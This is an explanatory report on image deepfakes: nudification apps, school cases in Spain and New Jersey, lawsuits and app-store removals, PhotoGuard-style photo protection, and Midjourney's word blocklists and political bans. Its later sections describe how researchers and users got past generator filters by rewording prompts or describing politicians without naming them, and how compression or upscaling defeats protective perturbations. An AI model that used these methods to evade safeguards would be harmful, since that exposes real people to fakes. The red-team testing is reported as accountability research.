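Missouri legislators filed versions of the Taylor Swift Act in both chambers in early 2024. A House committee passed one, but the Senate version failed without a public hearing. Missourinet's *Missouri senator Fitzwater revives Taylor Swift Act to fight deepfake misuse* (2026) reported that nobody spoke against the revived bill at a Senate committee hearing in January 2026. By mid-2026, no version had passed both chambers, according to Recording Law's *Missouri Deepfake Laws* (2026).

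## Nudification apps and the spread from celebrities to private people

A nudification app is a website, phone app or chat bot that turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. The user uploads the photo and presses a button, without writing a prompt or training a model. The people who made the Taylor Swift pictures apparently had to get around a company's filters, but users of these apps don't, because fake nudes are the product. The apps made a schoolgirl as easy to target as a singer, and in autumn 2023 cases at schools in Spain and New Jersey made the news around the world.

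### One photo and a few cents

According to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), nudification apps typically run on open-weight models such as Stable Diffusion or Flux. The operator runs the model on a server and automates the editing, which keeps the person's face and generates a nude body. Because the operator hosts the model, it could refuse any upload, but it has no commercial reason to.

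Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, went through 20 nudification websites in July 2024 as a new customer would. For ethical reasons they uploaded no photos, so their results describe what the sites advertised, not how well they worked. Nineteen of the 20 specialised in images of women. About half also offered to put the person in a sexual scene. On the cheapest paid plans, a picture cost 31 cents on average and 6 cents at the cheapest site.

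Ten of the sites stated that users needed the consent of the person in the photo, three of them only in the terms of service. None verified that consent. Seven required the person to be an adult, but only in the terms of service. Gibson and colleagues point out that pornography sites already have ways to verify performers' age and consent, which a service for consenting adults could copy.

Eight of the sites also ran affiliate schemes, and those that published their terms paid recruiters 25 to 50 percent of the revenue from new customers. Five sold access to their software, which buyers could use to open other sites. Closing one site may therefore leave the same software running under other names.

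Kaylee Williams, a doctoral student at Columbia University, examined 29 apps and found much the same bias. According to Bernard (2025), in *New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI 'Undressing' Apps*, all 29 could make sexual pictures of women, but only 12 could make them of men. The others gave men female bodies. Twenty-six apps had a free trial or a free tier, and about two thirds rewarded users for recruiting others. Almost half had some procedure for removing pictures. Williams included only apps that required users and subjects to be adults, so her sample probably overstates how careful such apps are.

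By March 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue had found 181 websites, with an average of 40 million unique visitors a month over the preceding winter. Of the 163 accessible from the UK, two checked users' ages. In 2023, Graphika counted 24 million visitors in a month to 34 providers. The trade has probably grown, but the later count included general editing and face-swapping tools that lacked safeguards, so some of its visitors may have come for other reasons.

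### Almendralejo

In August or September 2023, boys in Almendralejo, a town in south-west Spain, made fake nudes of 20 local girls aged 11 to 15. According to Sánchez Benítez (2025), whose commentary *¿Es posible sancionar penalmente en España la difusión de las deepfakes pornográficas?* quotes the judgment, the boys took the girls' photos from social media and used at least two tools, including ClothOff, that they had reached through links on Telegram. They shared the results in two WhatsApp groups.

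One girl reportedly swore to her parents that she had done nothing. A mother told Reuters that many of the girls were terrified, had anxiety attacks and "were afraid to tell and be blamed for it", according to Scottish Legal News' *Spain: Court punishes schoolboys for spreading AI deepfakes of girls*. The mothers filed a joint complaint, and the police identified the boys.

On 20 June 2024, the juvenile court in Badajoz found 15 boys responsible for 20 counts of degrading treatment and 20 of distributing child pornography, in a judgment the parties had agreed on. Spanish law already treated realistic artificial images of minors as child pornography, so the court did not need a law on deepfakes. Each boy received a year of supervised probation, with training in sex education, responsible use of technology and gender equality. The court returned their phones after a factory reset, which could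 not remove copies that other people had saved. Sánchez Benítez was surprised that the judgment did not mention compensation, and did not know whether the families had waived it.

Spain's data protection agency also fined one boy €2,000 for distributing the images, reasoning that a person's face is personal data. His family paid €1,200 because admitting the facts and paying voluntarily reduced the fine, according to Ara's *Groundbreaking sanction* (2025). Sánchez Benítez suspects that this punished the boy twice for the same act.

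### Westfield

In October 2023, some tenth-grade girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey told administrators that boys in their class had made and shared fake nudes of female classmates, Singer (2024) reported in The New York Times. In a letter to parents quoted by Good Morning America, the principal said the school was investigating and believed the images "have been deleted and are not being circulated".

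In February 2024, a student identified as Jane Doe sued a classmate in federal court. According to The Westfield Leader (2024), the complaint alleged that he had taken clothed photos of girls from social media, altered them and shared the results with other students. A local report in the AI Incident Database says Doe and her parents had cooperated with the police, hoping to learn how far the pictures had spread and get them deleted. The suit criticised the authorities' response but did not name any public body as a defendant.

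Francesca Mani, who was 14, learned from a school counsellor that four boys had admitted seeing a fake picture of her. Nearly five months later, her mother told Forbes that one of the suspected boys had been suspended for a day and that they had faced no other consequences, according to another report in the AI Incident Database. "They should not be walking those hallways with the girls," she said. New Jersey 101.5 reports that no boy faced criminal charges. Mani and her mother later campaigned for new state and federal laws.

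The two cases began in much the same way, but a court established what the boys had done and imposed consequences only in Almendralejo. Some later American cases also reached court. Fortune (2026) reported that two boys from Lancaster Country Day School in Pennsylvania had admitted making about 350 images of at least 59 girls in 2023 and 2024, when the boys were 14. They received probation in March 2026.

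### How many young people are affected

Thorn, an American child protection organisation, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). About one in eight knew someone who had been the target of a fake nude, and about one in 17 said it had happened to them. The first figure overstates how common victims are, because hundreds of students at a school can know about the same case. Both figures miss people who never found out that someone had made a fake nude of them.

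According to a Spanish government report, La Moncloa (2026), one in five young people in Spain report that AI-made nudes of them spread on social networks while they were minors. This is more than three times the share of victims in Thorn's survey. Differences in respondents' ages and the wording of the questions may explain some of the gap, but it is too large to treat either number as a precise estimate.

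### Who asks and who supplies

Schools usually learn of a case only when a picture reaches someone who reports it. The 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied shows demand more directly, because users post photos of the people they want to see undressed. The researchers collected 3,661 threads from 27 January to 8 March 2026. They used software to find the sexual images and then to identify which of those were AI-generated. This missed photos in which only the clothing had changed, so they trained another detector for those. They also checked 200 of the 8,203 videos by hand, found that more than 98 percent of the sample was AI-made sexual content, and counted all the videos as such.

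Two AI agents then classified whether each picture showed a celebrity, a category that included influencers with more than 10,000 followers. They were right about 88 of 100 test images. Private people made up 53 percent of the targets in images and 60 percent in videos. With that error rate, the image figure does not firmly establish a majority, since the agents could easily mistake a minor influencer for a private person. The requests are stronger evidence that most targets were private people, because 12,615 of the 16,876, or three quarters, concerned people who were not celebrities.

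Cui and colleagues compare their result with 4.7 percent in earlier research and conclude that the targets have shifted toward private people. The shift is plausible, but the comparison can't measure it because the earlier figure comes from other sites, and the best known of them, MrDeepFakes, accepted only celebrities. The share of private people still varies a great deal between sites. Fontana and colleagues classed as private 22.7 percent of the people whom users sexualised with Grok on X in February and March 2026.

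Suppliers answered at least 22.6 percent of the requests on the board, and they answered requests for fakes of celebrities only slightly more often than requests for fakes of private people. The overall rate is far higher than the 0.4 percent in the study by Medeiros and colleagues, probably in part because Cui and colleagues counted any fake in the same thread whose face matched the photo in the request, even if it wasn't a direct reply.

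A few suppliers had a large influence. The researchers identified 61 people who each posted at least five fakes under a name. Together they supplied 21 percent of the material. One posted 780 items, and requests peaked when this person opened a new thread. Some suppliers accepted only requests for fakes of private people. Some asked for the target's name and her relationship to the requester, which made it easier to connect the fake with a real woman. Others used free fakes to advertise paid commissions on private channels. Of the 61, 17 gave technical advice.

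Banning these 61 suppliers would presumably reduce the number of both requests and pictures. However, 91 percent of posts on the board were anonymous, so a banned supplier could keep posting anonymously.

### Suing the websites

Most lawsuits over fake nudes have targeted the people who made or shared them. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney instead sued over 16 nudification websites, a case that Indicator, a publication about digital deception, calls an exception. Particle.news' *San Francisco Wins Settlement in AI Deepfake Porn Lawsuit* reports that ten of the sites have since shut down. One operator, Briver, agreed to pay $100,000 and to stay out of the business. Another defendant, the developer Richard Tang, refused to stop. He argues that his tool is protected speech and invokes Section 230, an American law that shields online services from liability for what their users post.

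Ten closures are a good result for a single city, but they removed only a small part of the supply. In March 2026 there were 181 such websites. Some sites also disappear without a lawsuit. Four of the 24 that Gibson and colleagues started with were gone before San Francisco sued.

The operators of these apps can be hard to reach, as the case of ClothOff shows. In October 2025, a clinic at Yale Law School sued ClothOff's owners for a New Jersey teenager, who says that a classmate used the app on a photo of her at the beach in 2023. Mani's family is not part of this case. The company is registered in the British Virgin Islands, and the two developers named in the suit apparently live in Belarus. TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight deepfake porn* reported that the defendants had been hard even to find. Both big app stores had removed ClothOff and most social networks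 had banned it, but people could still use it on the web and through Telegram. Some states, including Minnesota, now ban the tools themselves. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported that the state can enforce its law while Elon Musk's company xAI challenges it.

Nudification operators in Belarus may still depend on American companies. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites an audit of 85 nudification sites, which found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 and that 53 let users sign in with a Google account. Withdrawing services like these can shut a site down quickly. MrDeepFakes, which had more than 650,000 users, closed in May 2025 after a service provider cut it off and it lost data.

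Payment companies have less power over nudification sites than they had over Civitai. Seventeen of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues studied accepted cryptocurrency, and five accepted nothing else. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue looked closely at 28 sites and found that some card payments passed through cryptocurrency intermediaries, which makes it harder for a card company to recognise the seller.

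### Meta's advertisers

Some apps got most of their customers by advertising on large social networks. CameraForensics' *The rise of nudifying tools and their threats to children* (2025) cites an analysis of one service in December 2024 that traced 90 percent of its traffic to Meta's platforms. In June 2025, Meta sued Joy Timeline HK, the company behind the CrushAI apps, in Hong Kong to stop it from advertising on Meta's platforms. Meta also promised to get better at detecting such ads.

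The Institute for Strategic Dialogue later found more than 600 identical ads for nudification tools that targeted British users of Facebook and Instagram between April and July 2025. Some may predate the lawsuit, but identical ads should be the easiest to catch because software only has to detect a copy.

From December 2025 to February 2026, the ten most visited nudification websites received 161 million visits. Facebook and Instagram together sent about 855,000 of these, or half a percent, and YouTube sent more than twice as many. This share isn't directly comparable to the 90 percent for a single service, and some ads may have led to phone apps instead of websites. Stopping ads would probably have a limited effect on the largest sites now, because over half of their visits were direct and another quarter came from unpaid search results.

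### Removals from the app stores

In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, a research group that monitors technology companies, reported finding dozens of nudification apps in Apple's and Google's app stores. The apps had earned about $117 million, of which the stores take up to 30 percent, and at least one was rated for ages nine and over, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Investigation finds dozens of AI "nudify" apps operating across the App Store*. The group later reported that the stores encouraged users to find such apps, according to 404 Media's *App Stores Push Users Toward Nudify Apps, New Research Shows*.

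In March 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could still easily find nudification apps with common search terms. In June, the same searches no longer returned them, so both stores had evidently acted, but only after repeated publicity and about five months after the first report.

A search for obvious terms will miss apps that present themselves as something else. Indicator reported that researchers tested 155 face-swapping apps from the two stores and found that 109 could make sexual fakes, while another 16 refused only some attempts. None of the apps described itself as a nudification app. To catch these apps, a store has to test what they do with a photo, and it could require a safety filter before accepting them. This takes more work than removing apps with suspicious names, but a filter would preserve the harmless uses of face-swapping.

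### Altering the photo in advance

Some researchers have tried to protect the photo itself. PhotoGuard, which Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues presented in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (2023), adds a faint pattern that people barely notice but that misleads an image generator. It exploits the way Stable Diffusion compresses a photo into a smaller grid of numbers before editing it. PhotoGuard looks for a pattern $\delta$ that makes this grid resemble the grid of an unrelated picture, such as a plain grey square:

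$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert E(x+\delta) - z_{\text{grey}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{with every } |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the photo, $E$ is the part of the generator that compresses it, and $z_{\text{grey}}$ is the compressed grey square. The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the change small. If $\varepsilon$ were 8 on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale, for example, a value of 120 could move only to between 112 and 128. The program starts with a random or empty pattern and adjusts it many times, each time to reduce the difference. The generator then works from a misleading version of the photo, so the edit looks unrealistic.

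In a stronger version, the researchers chose the pattern so that the finished edit, not just the compressed photo, came out close to the grey square. This required calculating how each pixel affects the result through the denoising steps. The calculation used so much memory that they included only a few of those steps.

Both versions disrupted edits by the Stable Diffusion model that PhotoGuard was designed against. But *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (Sandoval-Segura, Geiping and Goldstein, 2023) soon showed that saving a protected photo as a JPEG could remove much of the effect. JPEG compression discards fine detail, including much of the pattern. Social networks routinely compress uploaded photos, so the protection might fail even if nobody tried to defeat it.

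In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested tools meant to stop people from fine-tuning a model on an artist's pictures. They found that simple methods, such as enlarging the pictures with ordinary software, could get around all of them. These tools share a weakness with those that guard against editing, because the owner has to choose a pattern before publishing a photo, while an attacker can wait for a better model or a new way of cleaning the image.

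Salman and colleagues had expected this problem. They proposed that companies developing generators provide the protection and make sure their future models still respond to it. A company such as OpenAI could do that, but it can already refuse to make the edit. The operator of a nudification site would have good reason to choose a model that ignores the pattern. The photo must also have been protected beforehand, and the boys in Pennsylvania took some of the photos they used from yearbooks and FaceTime calls.

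## Midjourney, the fake arrest of Donald Trump and the banned words

Unlike fake nudes, fake pictures of politicians do harm mainly when people believe them, and in March 2023 they became realistic enough for many people to mistake them for photographs. The best-known examples from that month show Pope Francis in a white puffer coat and police arresting Donald Trump. Both came from Midjourney, a hosted generator run by a San Francisco company of the same name. The company first responded by banning a word, and a year later it blocked pictures of two presidential candidates.

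### Fifty pictures of an arrest

On Saturday 18 March 2023, Trump predicted that he would be arrested the following Tuesday over alleged hush money payments to the adult film actress Stormy Daniels. A fake picture of the arrest, in which one police officer had no index finger, appeared the same day. The fact-checking site Snopes traced it to a Twitter account that presented it as exclusive news of an FBI raid on Trump's Florida home, without mentioning AI.

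Eliot Higgins, the founder of Bellingcat, reached a much larger audience on Monday without trying to deceive anyone. He used Midjourney to make 50 pictures in which police chase and tackle Trump in New York, and Trump goes to prison, escapes and eats burgers in what looks like a McDonald's. He captioned them "Making pictures of Trump getting arrested while waiting for Trump's arrest", as quoted in *AI Images Visualizing Trump’s Arrest Send Internet Into a Frenzy* (Michael, 2023), and named Midjourney as the tool in a follow-up tweet. The post had 4.9 million views by Wednesday, and The Decoder's *Fake images of Trump's arrest herald the Deepfake era* soon reported well over five million.

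Higgins told BuzzFeed News that the pictures had formed a narrative he found amusing, and that he hadn't intended "any clever criticism". He also thought their flaws showed they were fake. In some, Trump wears a police utility belt, and in others faces and hands are distorted.

But the label was in the text of the tweets, so anyone who copied the pictures could leave it out. Lajka and Marcelo (2023), in *That photo of Trump being tackled by police isn’t what you think*, found an Instagram post with more than 79,000 likes that presented some of the pictures as genuine. Shirin Anlen of the human rights organisation Witness told them that a maker's disclaimer was not enough because pictures could be shared without it. Twitter users attached corrections to some of the tweets through Community Notes, the site's crowd-sourced fact-checking system. Meta's fact-checking partners marked some copies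 as "false" or "missing context".

Higgins then lost access to Midjourney. He assumed that the pictures were the reason and did not complain, telling BuzzFeed News, "I suspect it was pushing my luck." The company did not answer reporters' questions, so the ban is known only from his account. It is also unclear which rule he had broken. The Decoder noted that Midjourney's guidelines at the time prohibited disrespectful and aggressive images but did not mention political content.

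Around the same time, Midjourney began to refuse any prompt containing the word "arrested". The pictures had already spread widely online, and The Decoder found that users could still get the same scene by wording the prompt differently. One subscriber said on Discord, through which people used Midjourney, that they had cancelled a $50 monthly plan because of the ban.

### What version 5 changed

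In August 2022, Midjourney's founder and chief executive, David Holz, told The Verge, "You can't really force it to make a deepfake right now." Midjourney's pictures tended to look like paintings at the time, which seemed to offer some protection. A March 2023 Washington Post report, which Prasashan reposted, describes how later updates removed that protection.

Version 5, released that month, made more photorealistic pictures and drew hands and fingers much better, according to The Decoder. Badly drawn hands had been the quickest way to recognise a generated picture. Lajka and Marcelo write that the new version could also convincingly imitate the style of news agency photos. This matters for political fakes because people expect to see press photos of a real arrest. Higgins was less impressed, saying the faces "always look a bit weird".

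The picture of Pope Francis in a puffer jacket had fewer obvious faults. Snopes found that it first appeared in a Reddit forum for Midjourney users, as one of four views, and went viral on 25 March. But TheWrap's *Creator of Viral Pope Photo in Puffer Jacket Was Tripping on Mushrooms* says it appeared on Facebook first. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Ethics of Creating A.I.-Generated Images of Public Figures* reported that millions of Twitter users saw it. Its maker, a Chicago construction worker who gave only the name Pablo Xavier, said he "just thought it was funny to see the Pope in a funny jacket".

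Many people admired the Pope's coat without suspecting that the image was fake. The model and author Chrissy Teigen tweeted that she "didn't give it a second thought" (Fortune, 2023). Trump's arrest would have led the news worldwide, so anyone in doubt could check it within a minute, but few people would bother to check what the Pope was wearing. Xavier later said that nobody should use AI to make pictures of public figures.

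The Pope picture also shows the limits of banning words. A user could request it by naming only a famous person and an item of clothing, and no sensible list would ban "Pope" or "coat".

### How a list of banned words goes wrong

A word blocklist program compares each word in a prompt with a list of banned words. If any word matches, the program refuses the prompt without sending it to the image model. The check takes almost no computing power, and a new word is blocked as soon as somebody adds it to the list. This suited a company with about 11 full-time staff and some three dozen moderators and guides.

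The program doesn't consider what the rest of the sentence means, so it refuses harmless prompts that contain a banned word (false positives) and accepts harmful prompts that don't (false negatives). As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 prompts a day contain a certain word and 50 of them ask for a fake arrest of a real politician, while another 50 prompts ask for the same thing in other words. Banning the word stops half of the 100 harmful requests and refuses 950 harmless ones. The company can reduce false negatives by also banning the words used in the other 50 prompts, but this adds false positives because each of those words has harmless uses too.

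Midjourney's list of banned words had already shown both problems with sexual images. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn* (2023) reported in February that users could not type "placenta", "cervix" or "fallopian tubes", a measure the company described as temporary. Some users who tried were locked out for a while. In The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion* (2023), a data analyst describes being refused a cheerful picture of a placenta for a friend who studies the organ. Midjourney allowed "liver" and "kidney", and it would draw a stethoscope but not a speculum.

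The list of banned words had blocked a biologist's present, but it still let through the kind of picture it was meant to prevent. When the analyst used a variant spelling of a banned medical term, Midjourney returned nudity and injured bodies. The reporter tried the same thing and got worse images.

When Midjourney refused a prompt, it named the blocked word, at least in the cases The Intercept described. This is fair to honest users, who can rephrase, but it also shows people trying to evade the filter which word to replace. Holz kept the full list of banned words secret. According to the Post report, he said the company had blocked words about various countries after complaints from local users, and users found that "Afghanistan" was among them.

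Bill Howe, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told The Intercept that companies "lock down the prompts" because it is the cheapest and quickest option, and that this produces "tons of false positives and tons of false negatives". Howe would rather remove or rebalance sexualised pictures in the training data. That is a good way to fix a model that turns a medical examination into pornography, though OpenAI's experience suggests that such filtering also has side effects. It would do little to prevent images of a fake arrest, because these combine a politician and police officers, who all appear in ordinary photos.

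Holz told The Intercept in April that he was testing algorithms that "won't rely on 'banned words'". With version 5.1, Midjourney replaced the list with what it called an AI moderator, which analyzed words in context. According to The Decoder, a fast model scanned each prompt, and if the prompt was flagged, the user could appeal to a slower and more capable model. Because the second model was expensive to run, users got 25 appeals a day, though successful appeals didn't count toward the limit. Midjourney hoped this would give innocent prompts "an almost 100% chance" of getting through.

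The appeals deal only with false positives, because users appeal only when their requests are refused. The first, faster model determined whether the new system also caught more harmful requests. A little evidence suggests that the system became stricter about politics. Boucher (2023), an artist who kept records of his prompts, found in July that Midjourney refused to draw political scenes it had drawn in April, including some with Joe Biden.

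### The rule on Xi Jinping

Until then, the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, appears to have been the only world leader Midjourney protected. In March 2023, The Decoder could make pictures of Vladimir Putin, Trump, Biden and Angela Merkel, but not of Xi. OpenAI refused to make pictures of politicians from any country. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2023) dates Midjourney's rule to 2022. "We just want to minimize drama," Holz had written on Discord, adding that political satire in China was "pretty not-okay" and might eventually endanger people there who used the service. Fox News reported that he had imposed the ban only after users abused the tool.

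Holz also argued that letting people in China use Midjourney was "more important than your ability to generate satire", and denied that money was the motive. The Post reported that Midjourney's lawyers had named Holz in a court filing as the only person with a financial interest in the company. Access to the Chinese market would have benefited him more than anyone, though that doesn't prove he was insincere.

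Sarah McLaughlin of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, criticized the rule in Techdirt's *Midjourney CEO Says ‘Political Satire In China Is Pretty Not Okay’*. The rule applied to users everywhere, so people in the United States could not make fun of Xi, and McLaughlin warned that it would teach other authoritarian leaders that repression at home can improve their image abroad. She also found it paternalistic. Chinese citizens had held up blank sheets of paper a few months earlier to protest against censorship, and some of them might want to mock their own government. The British researcher Henry Ajder told the Post that the rule would limit Chinese activists and looked like a double standard.

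Holz's concern for users in China had some basis, since other members could see everyone's prompts and pictures by default. But it would justify restricting or warning users in China, or making their images private, rather than a worldwide ban. McLaughlin points out that the video service Zoom stopped applying Chinese law to users outside China after similar criticism in 2020.

The ban was also easy to get around. The Post's reporters immediately got a picture of Xi by slightly rewording his title, and a Taiwanese website published a guide to mocking him with Midjourney. The rule was offensive in principle, and it gave Chinese users little of the safety that was supposed to justify it.

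### Blocking Biden and Trump

By early 2024, Holz was considering a similar block for the American election, though he told users in February that pictures of Trump were fun and that he made them too, according to Engadget's *Midjourney might ban Biden and Trump images this election season*. *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms* (O'Brien, 2024) reported that on 13 March he told several hundred users it was time to "put some foots down on election-related stuff for a bit". Holz gave no details and called the measure temporary. He said he did not care much about political speech and did not want to spend all his time policing it. Midjourney was also the only maker of a leading image generator that had not joined the industry's election pledge that February.

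The block worked on plain requests. When Associated Press reporters asked for a harmless scene with both candidates, Midjourney refused, and a second attempt triggered an "abuse alert". PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Trump and Biden Ahead of Election* (2024) reports a test in which the filter also caught a description without names. Users later saw a message that attributed the block to a community vote, according to DIYPhotography's *Midjourney thinks Donald Trump is still the US president*.

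By summer, Midjourney's word filter had an obvious gap. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Midjourney Thinks Donald Trump is President* (2024) reported that when Engadget reporters asked for a picture of the US president without naming anyone, they got four pictures of Trump, who was not president at the time. The training data had presumably linked the title more strongly with Trump than with Biden. Checking the finished pictures for either man's face would have caught this whatever the wording. Midjourney hosts its own model, so it could have added such a check, but it either had none or had a weak one.

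Holz predicted that people who really wanted deepfakes would use tools "fine tuned on specific people", which would work better than Midjourney. The thousands of celebrity LoRAs on Civitai suggest he was right about those people. But his prediction is a poor excuse for a weak filter, because someone who makes a political picture on a whim is unlikely to train a model for it.

### Two tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate

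Midjourney announced its block a week after bad publicity from a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. *Fake Image Factories*, published in early March, tested whether four image generators would help someone spread lies about the American election. It covered Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, Microsoft's Image Creator and Stability AI's DreamStudio, a website for the company's own models.

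The researchers wrote 40 prompts. Half asked for Trump or Biden in compromising situations, and half for scenes that might support claims of voter fraud or intimidation. In February they gave all 40 to each of the four tools, for a total of 160 test runs. They entered each prompt as written, then tried up to five rewrites to get past a refusal or make the picture more realistic, and kept the best result. A run counted as a safety failure if the picture matched the request and at least two of three researchers thought it looked realistic and could mislead people.

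The tools failed in 41 percent of runs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not state a separate failure rate for DreamStudio on candidates, but the published percentages imply 30 percent.

| Tool | Candidates (20 runs) | Voting (20 runs) | All 40 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Image Creator | 0% | 75% | 38% |
| DreamStudio | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| ChatGPT Plus | 0% | 55% | 28% |
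| All four | 24% | 59% | 41% |

The first two columns show that ChatGPT Plus and Image Creator, which both used DALL-E 3, blocked every misleading picture of a candidate, even after the prompts were rewritten, but failed more than half the time on voting. A filter can detect a candidate's name or face, but a picture of ballots in a rubbish bin contains neither. The voting scenes also often broke no rule that a filter could apply. One theme was an unreasonably long queue outside a polling place, which happens in real elections, and a newspaper might well want such a picture.

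DreamStudio scored low mainly because the researchers rejected many of its pictures for obvious errors, not because it was safe. It rarely refused a prompt, and a better model with the same filters would have produced more realistic pictures and so done worse on this test. By contrast, ChatGPT Plus produced no realistic pictures from the original prompts, so all its failures came from rewritten prompts.

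The second test, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories II*, followed in June 2024, three months after Midjourney's block. It covered only Midjourney and ChatGPT, and six politicians: Biden, Trump, the German, French and Polish leaders, and the president of the European Commission. The center's *AI election misinformation* (2024) reports that Midjourney failed in 40 percent of all tests and in 50 percent of those on Biden and Trump, while ChatGPT failed in 3.3 percent. The researchers sometimes got the picture by making a trivial change to a prompt that Midjourney had refused, and they sometimes described a politician instead of using the name. Midjourney did not respond when the news agency AFP asked for comment, according to Dawn.

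The numbers are too small to treat the fall from 65 to 50 percent as a modest success for the block. Even if the first 20 prompts had been a random sample, 13 failures would be compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 43 to 82 percent. The second test was also not an exact repeat of the first.

The comparison between politicians is more damaging, because Midjourney appears to have failed more often on Biden and Trump, whom the announced block covered, than on the four Europeans, whom it did not. If it failed in 50 percent of the tests on the two Americans but 40 percent of all tests, its failure rate for the Europeans must have been below 40 percent. The model may have drawn Biden and Trump more convincingly because it had learned from more photos of them. But there is no sign that the block protected them against someone willing to try a few times.

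### From a successful test to actual harm

These tests show that a moderately persistent person with a subscription could make such pictures. They also compare the tools fairly, since the researchers used the same procedure on each. They don't measure how often ordinary users made misleading pictures, whether anyone posted them or whether they deceived anyone who saw them. A rate of 65 percent means that 26 of 40 prompts eventually produced a usable picture, not that 65 percent of Midjourney's political pictures were disinformation.

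The first report offered some evidence of real use. Its researchers searched the pictures that Midjourney makes visible to subscribers and found some of Trump's arrest and of Trump playing golf with Putin. Some were surely jokes, like the ones Higgins posted. The researchers also calculated that the number of Community Notes on X mentioning AI-made images had grown by an average of 130 percent a month over the previous year. Twelve months of steady growth at that rate would multiply the notes about 22,000 times, so the average probably reflects a few large jumps from very low numbers. More volunteers writing notes would also raise the count.

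Greene and colleagues, who sent the same 400 prompts to three other services every week, criticise tests like these for using few prompts on narrow topics at a single moment. Their own results show that tests a week or two apart can reach opposite conclusions about the same service. Stability AI blocked almost nothing until late October 2024, when its blocking rate rose to about 64 percent overall and 96 percent for people on the two presidential tickets. The restriction ended two weeks after the election, and the company had announced no change of policy. A third service, StarryAI, blocked none of 7,200 requests.

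Greene and colleagues could automate their study because all three companies let outside programs send requests. Midjourney rarely offers such access and forbids automation, so a weekly audit on that scale would break its rules. Outsiders are therefore mostly limited to small tests by hand. A company that objects to such tests could easily make better ones possible.

Consumer tools are still worth testing, even though a propaganda agency could run its own model. Greene and colleagues cite research that found ordinary users, not influence campaigns, produce most of the misleading political content on social media. After the pictures of March 2023, Senator Mark Warner, then chairman of the Intelligence Committee, warned developers that they could be liable for "reasonably foreseeable" harm, Press Herald reported. The tests may therefore also have legal weight, because a company that has read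 two such reports about its product can hardly claim that it did not foresee the pictures.

In the best-known case, Higgins did not intend to mislead anyone and told everyone what he had done. The deception began when other people copied the pictures, which differs from the sequence assumed in the tests. Under the definition in *Fake Image Factories*, a test of Midjourney could correctly count his thread as 50 safety failures, but the likes on Instagram came from a caption that somebody else wrote.

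### Midjourney's rules in 2026

As of June 2026, Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* prohibit images that could help someone harass, defame or otherwise harm a real person, famous or not, as well as offensive or inflammatory images of celebrities and public figures. Users may not make images to spread misinformation, for political campaigns or to try to influence an election. The guidelines do not generally ban pictures of real people, and they do not name any politician. The election rule is older than the block on Biden and Trump, since *Fake Image Factories* quotes it in nearly the same words.

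Midjourney's guidelines ban all nudity and sexualised imagery. Its Editor changes existing pictures, so it creates the same risk for private people as any other program that accepts a photo. Midjourney promises "especially strict action" against anyone who tries to sexualise a real person with the Editor, and says that offenders will lose access without a refund.

Most of the political rules depend on what the user intends to do with a picture, which a filter cannot detect, so Midjourney makes users responsible for following them. It blocks some text and images automatically, but warns that a prompt may be forbidden even if the filter accepts it. ConductAtlas' *Automatic blocking of certain inputs* (2026), a record of changes in companies' terms, found this clause still in place on 11 September 2026. Midjourney can also punish users for violating the "spirit" of its guidelines, even if the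 guidelines do not explicitly prohibit what they did. Someone who posted a labelled joke about a president's arrest today would therefore know little more than Higgins did about whether they could lose their account for it.

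## Fabricated images in election campaigns, their effects and the laws against them

Eliot Higgins made his pictures of Trump's arrest independently of any campaign. Less than three months later, a rival presidential campaign used fake pictures of Trump against him, and in August 2024 Trump himself posted fake pictures to falsely claim Taylor Swift's support. Reviews of that year's elections found little evidence that such images changed any result. By then California, Minnesota and other states had passed laws against such images, and federal judges have since blocked several of these laws because they restrict political speech, including satire.

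### Trump embracing Fauci

In June 2023, Florida governor Ron DeSantis was Trump's main rival for the Republican nomination. Bangor Daily News (2023) reported that his campaign's @DeSantisWarRoom account had posted a 40-second video on Twitter criticising Trump for not firing Anthony Fauci, the infectious disease official whom many conservatives blamed for Covid-19 restrictions. Trump hugs a beaming Fauci in one picture and kisses him on the nose in another, according to Reuters' *With apparently fake photos, DeSantis raises AI ante*.

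The DeSantis campaign put fake images of Trump and Fauci hugging in a collage with genuine photos of the two men and did not label the fakes. Reporters were fairly sure the images were false but less sure how they had been made. Semafor's *DeSantis campaign shares fake Trump/Fauci images, prompting new AI fears* (2023) called them "AI-generated or otherwise doctored". The genuine photos made the fakes more believable. Trump and Fauci had also stood next to each other at many press briefings, so a hug was much harder to rule out than an arrest that no newspaper had reported.

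Twitter users added a correction through Community Notes. J.D. Vance, then a senator who had endorsed Trump, called the pictures "completely unacceptable" and refused to share them, Semafor reported. Trump's side replied, "Fake images from a fake campaign for a fake candidate" (Elkind and Murray, 2023, *Trump, DeSantis camps trade blows over AI-generated images of ex-president hugging Fauci*). The news coverage probably showed the pictures to many people who had never heard of the account, though mostly with an explanation that they were fake. DeSantis was already far behind, so his loss of the nomination is not evidence of how the pictures affected voters.

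### An endorsement that Swift never gave

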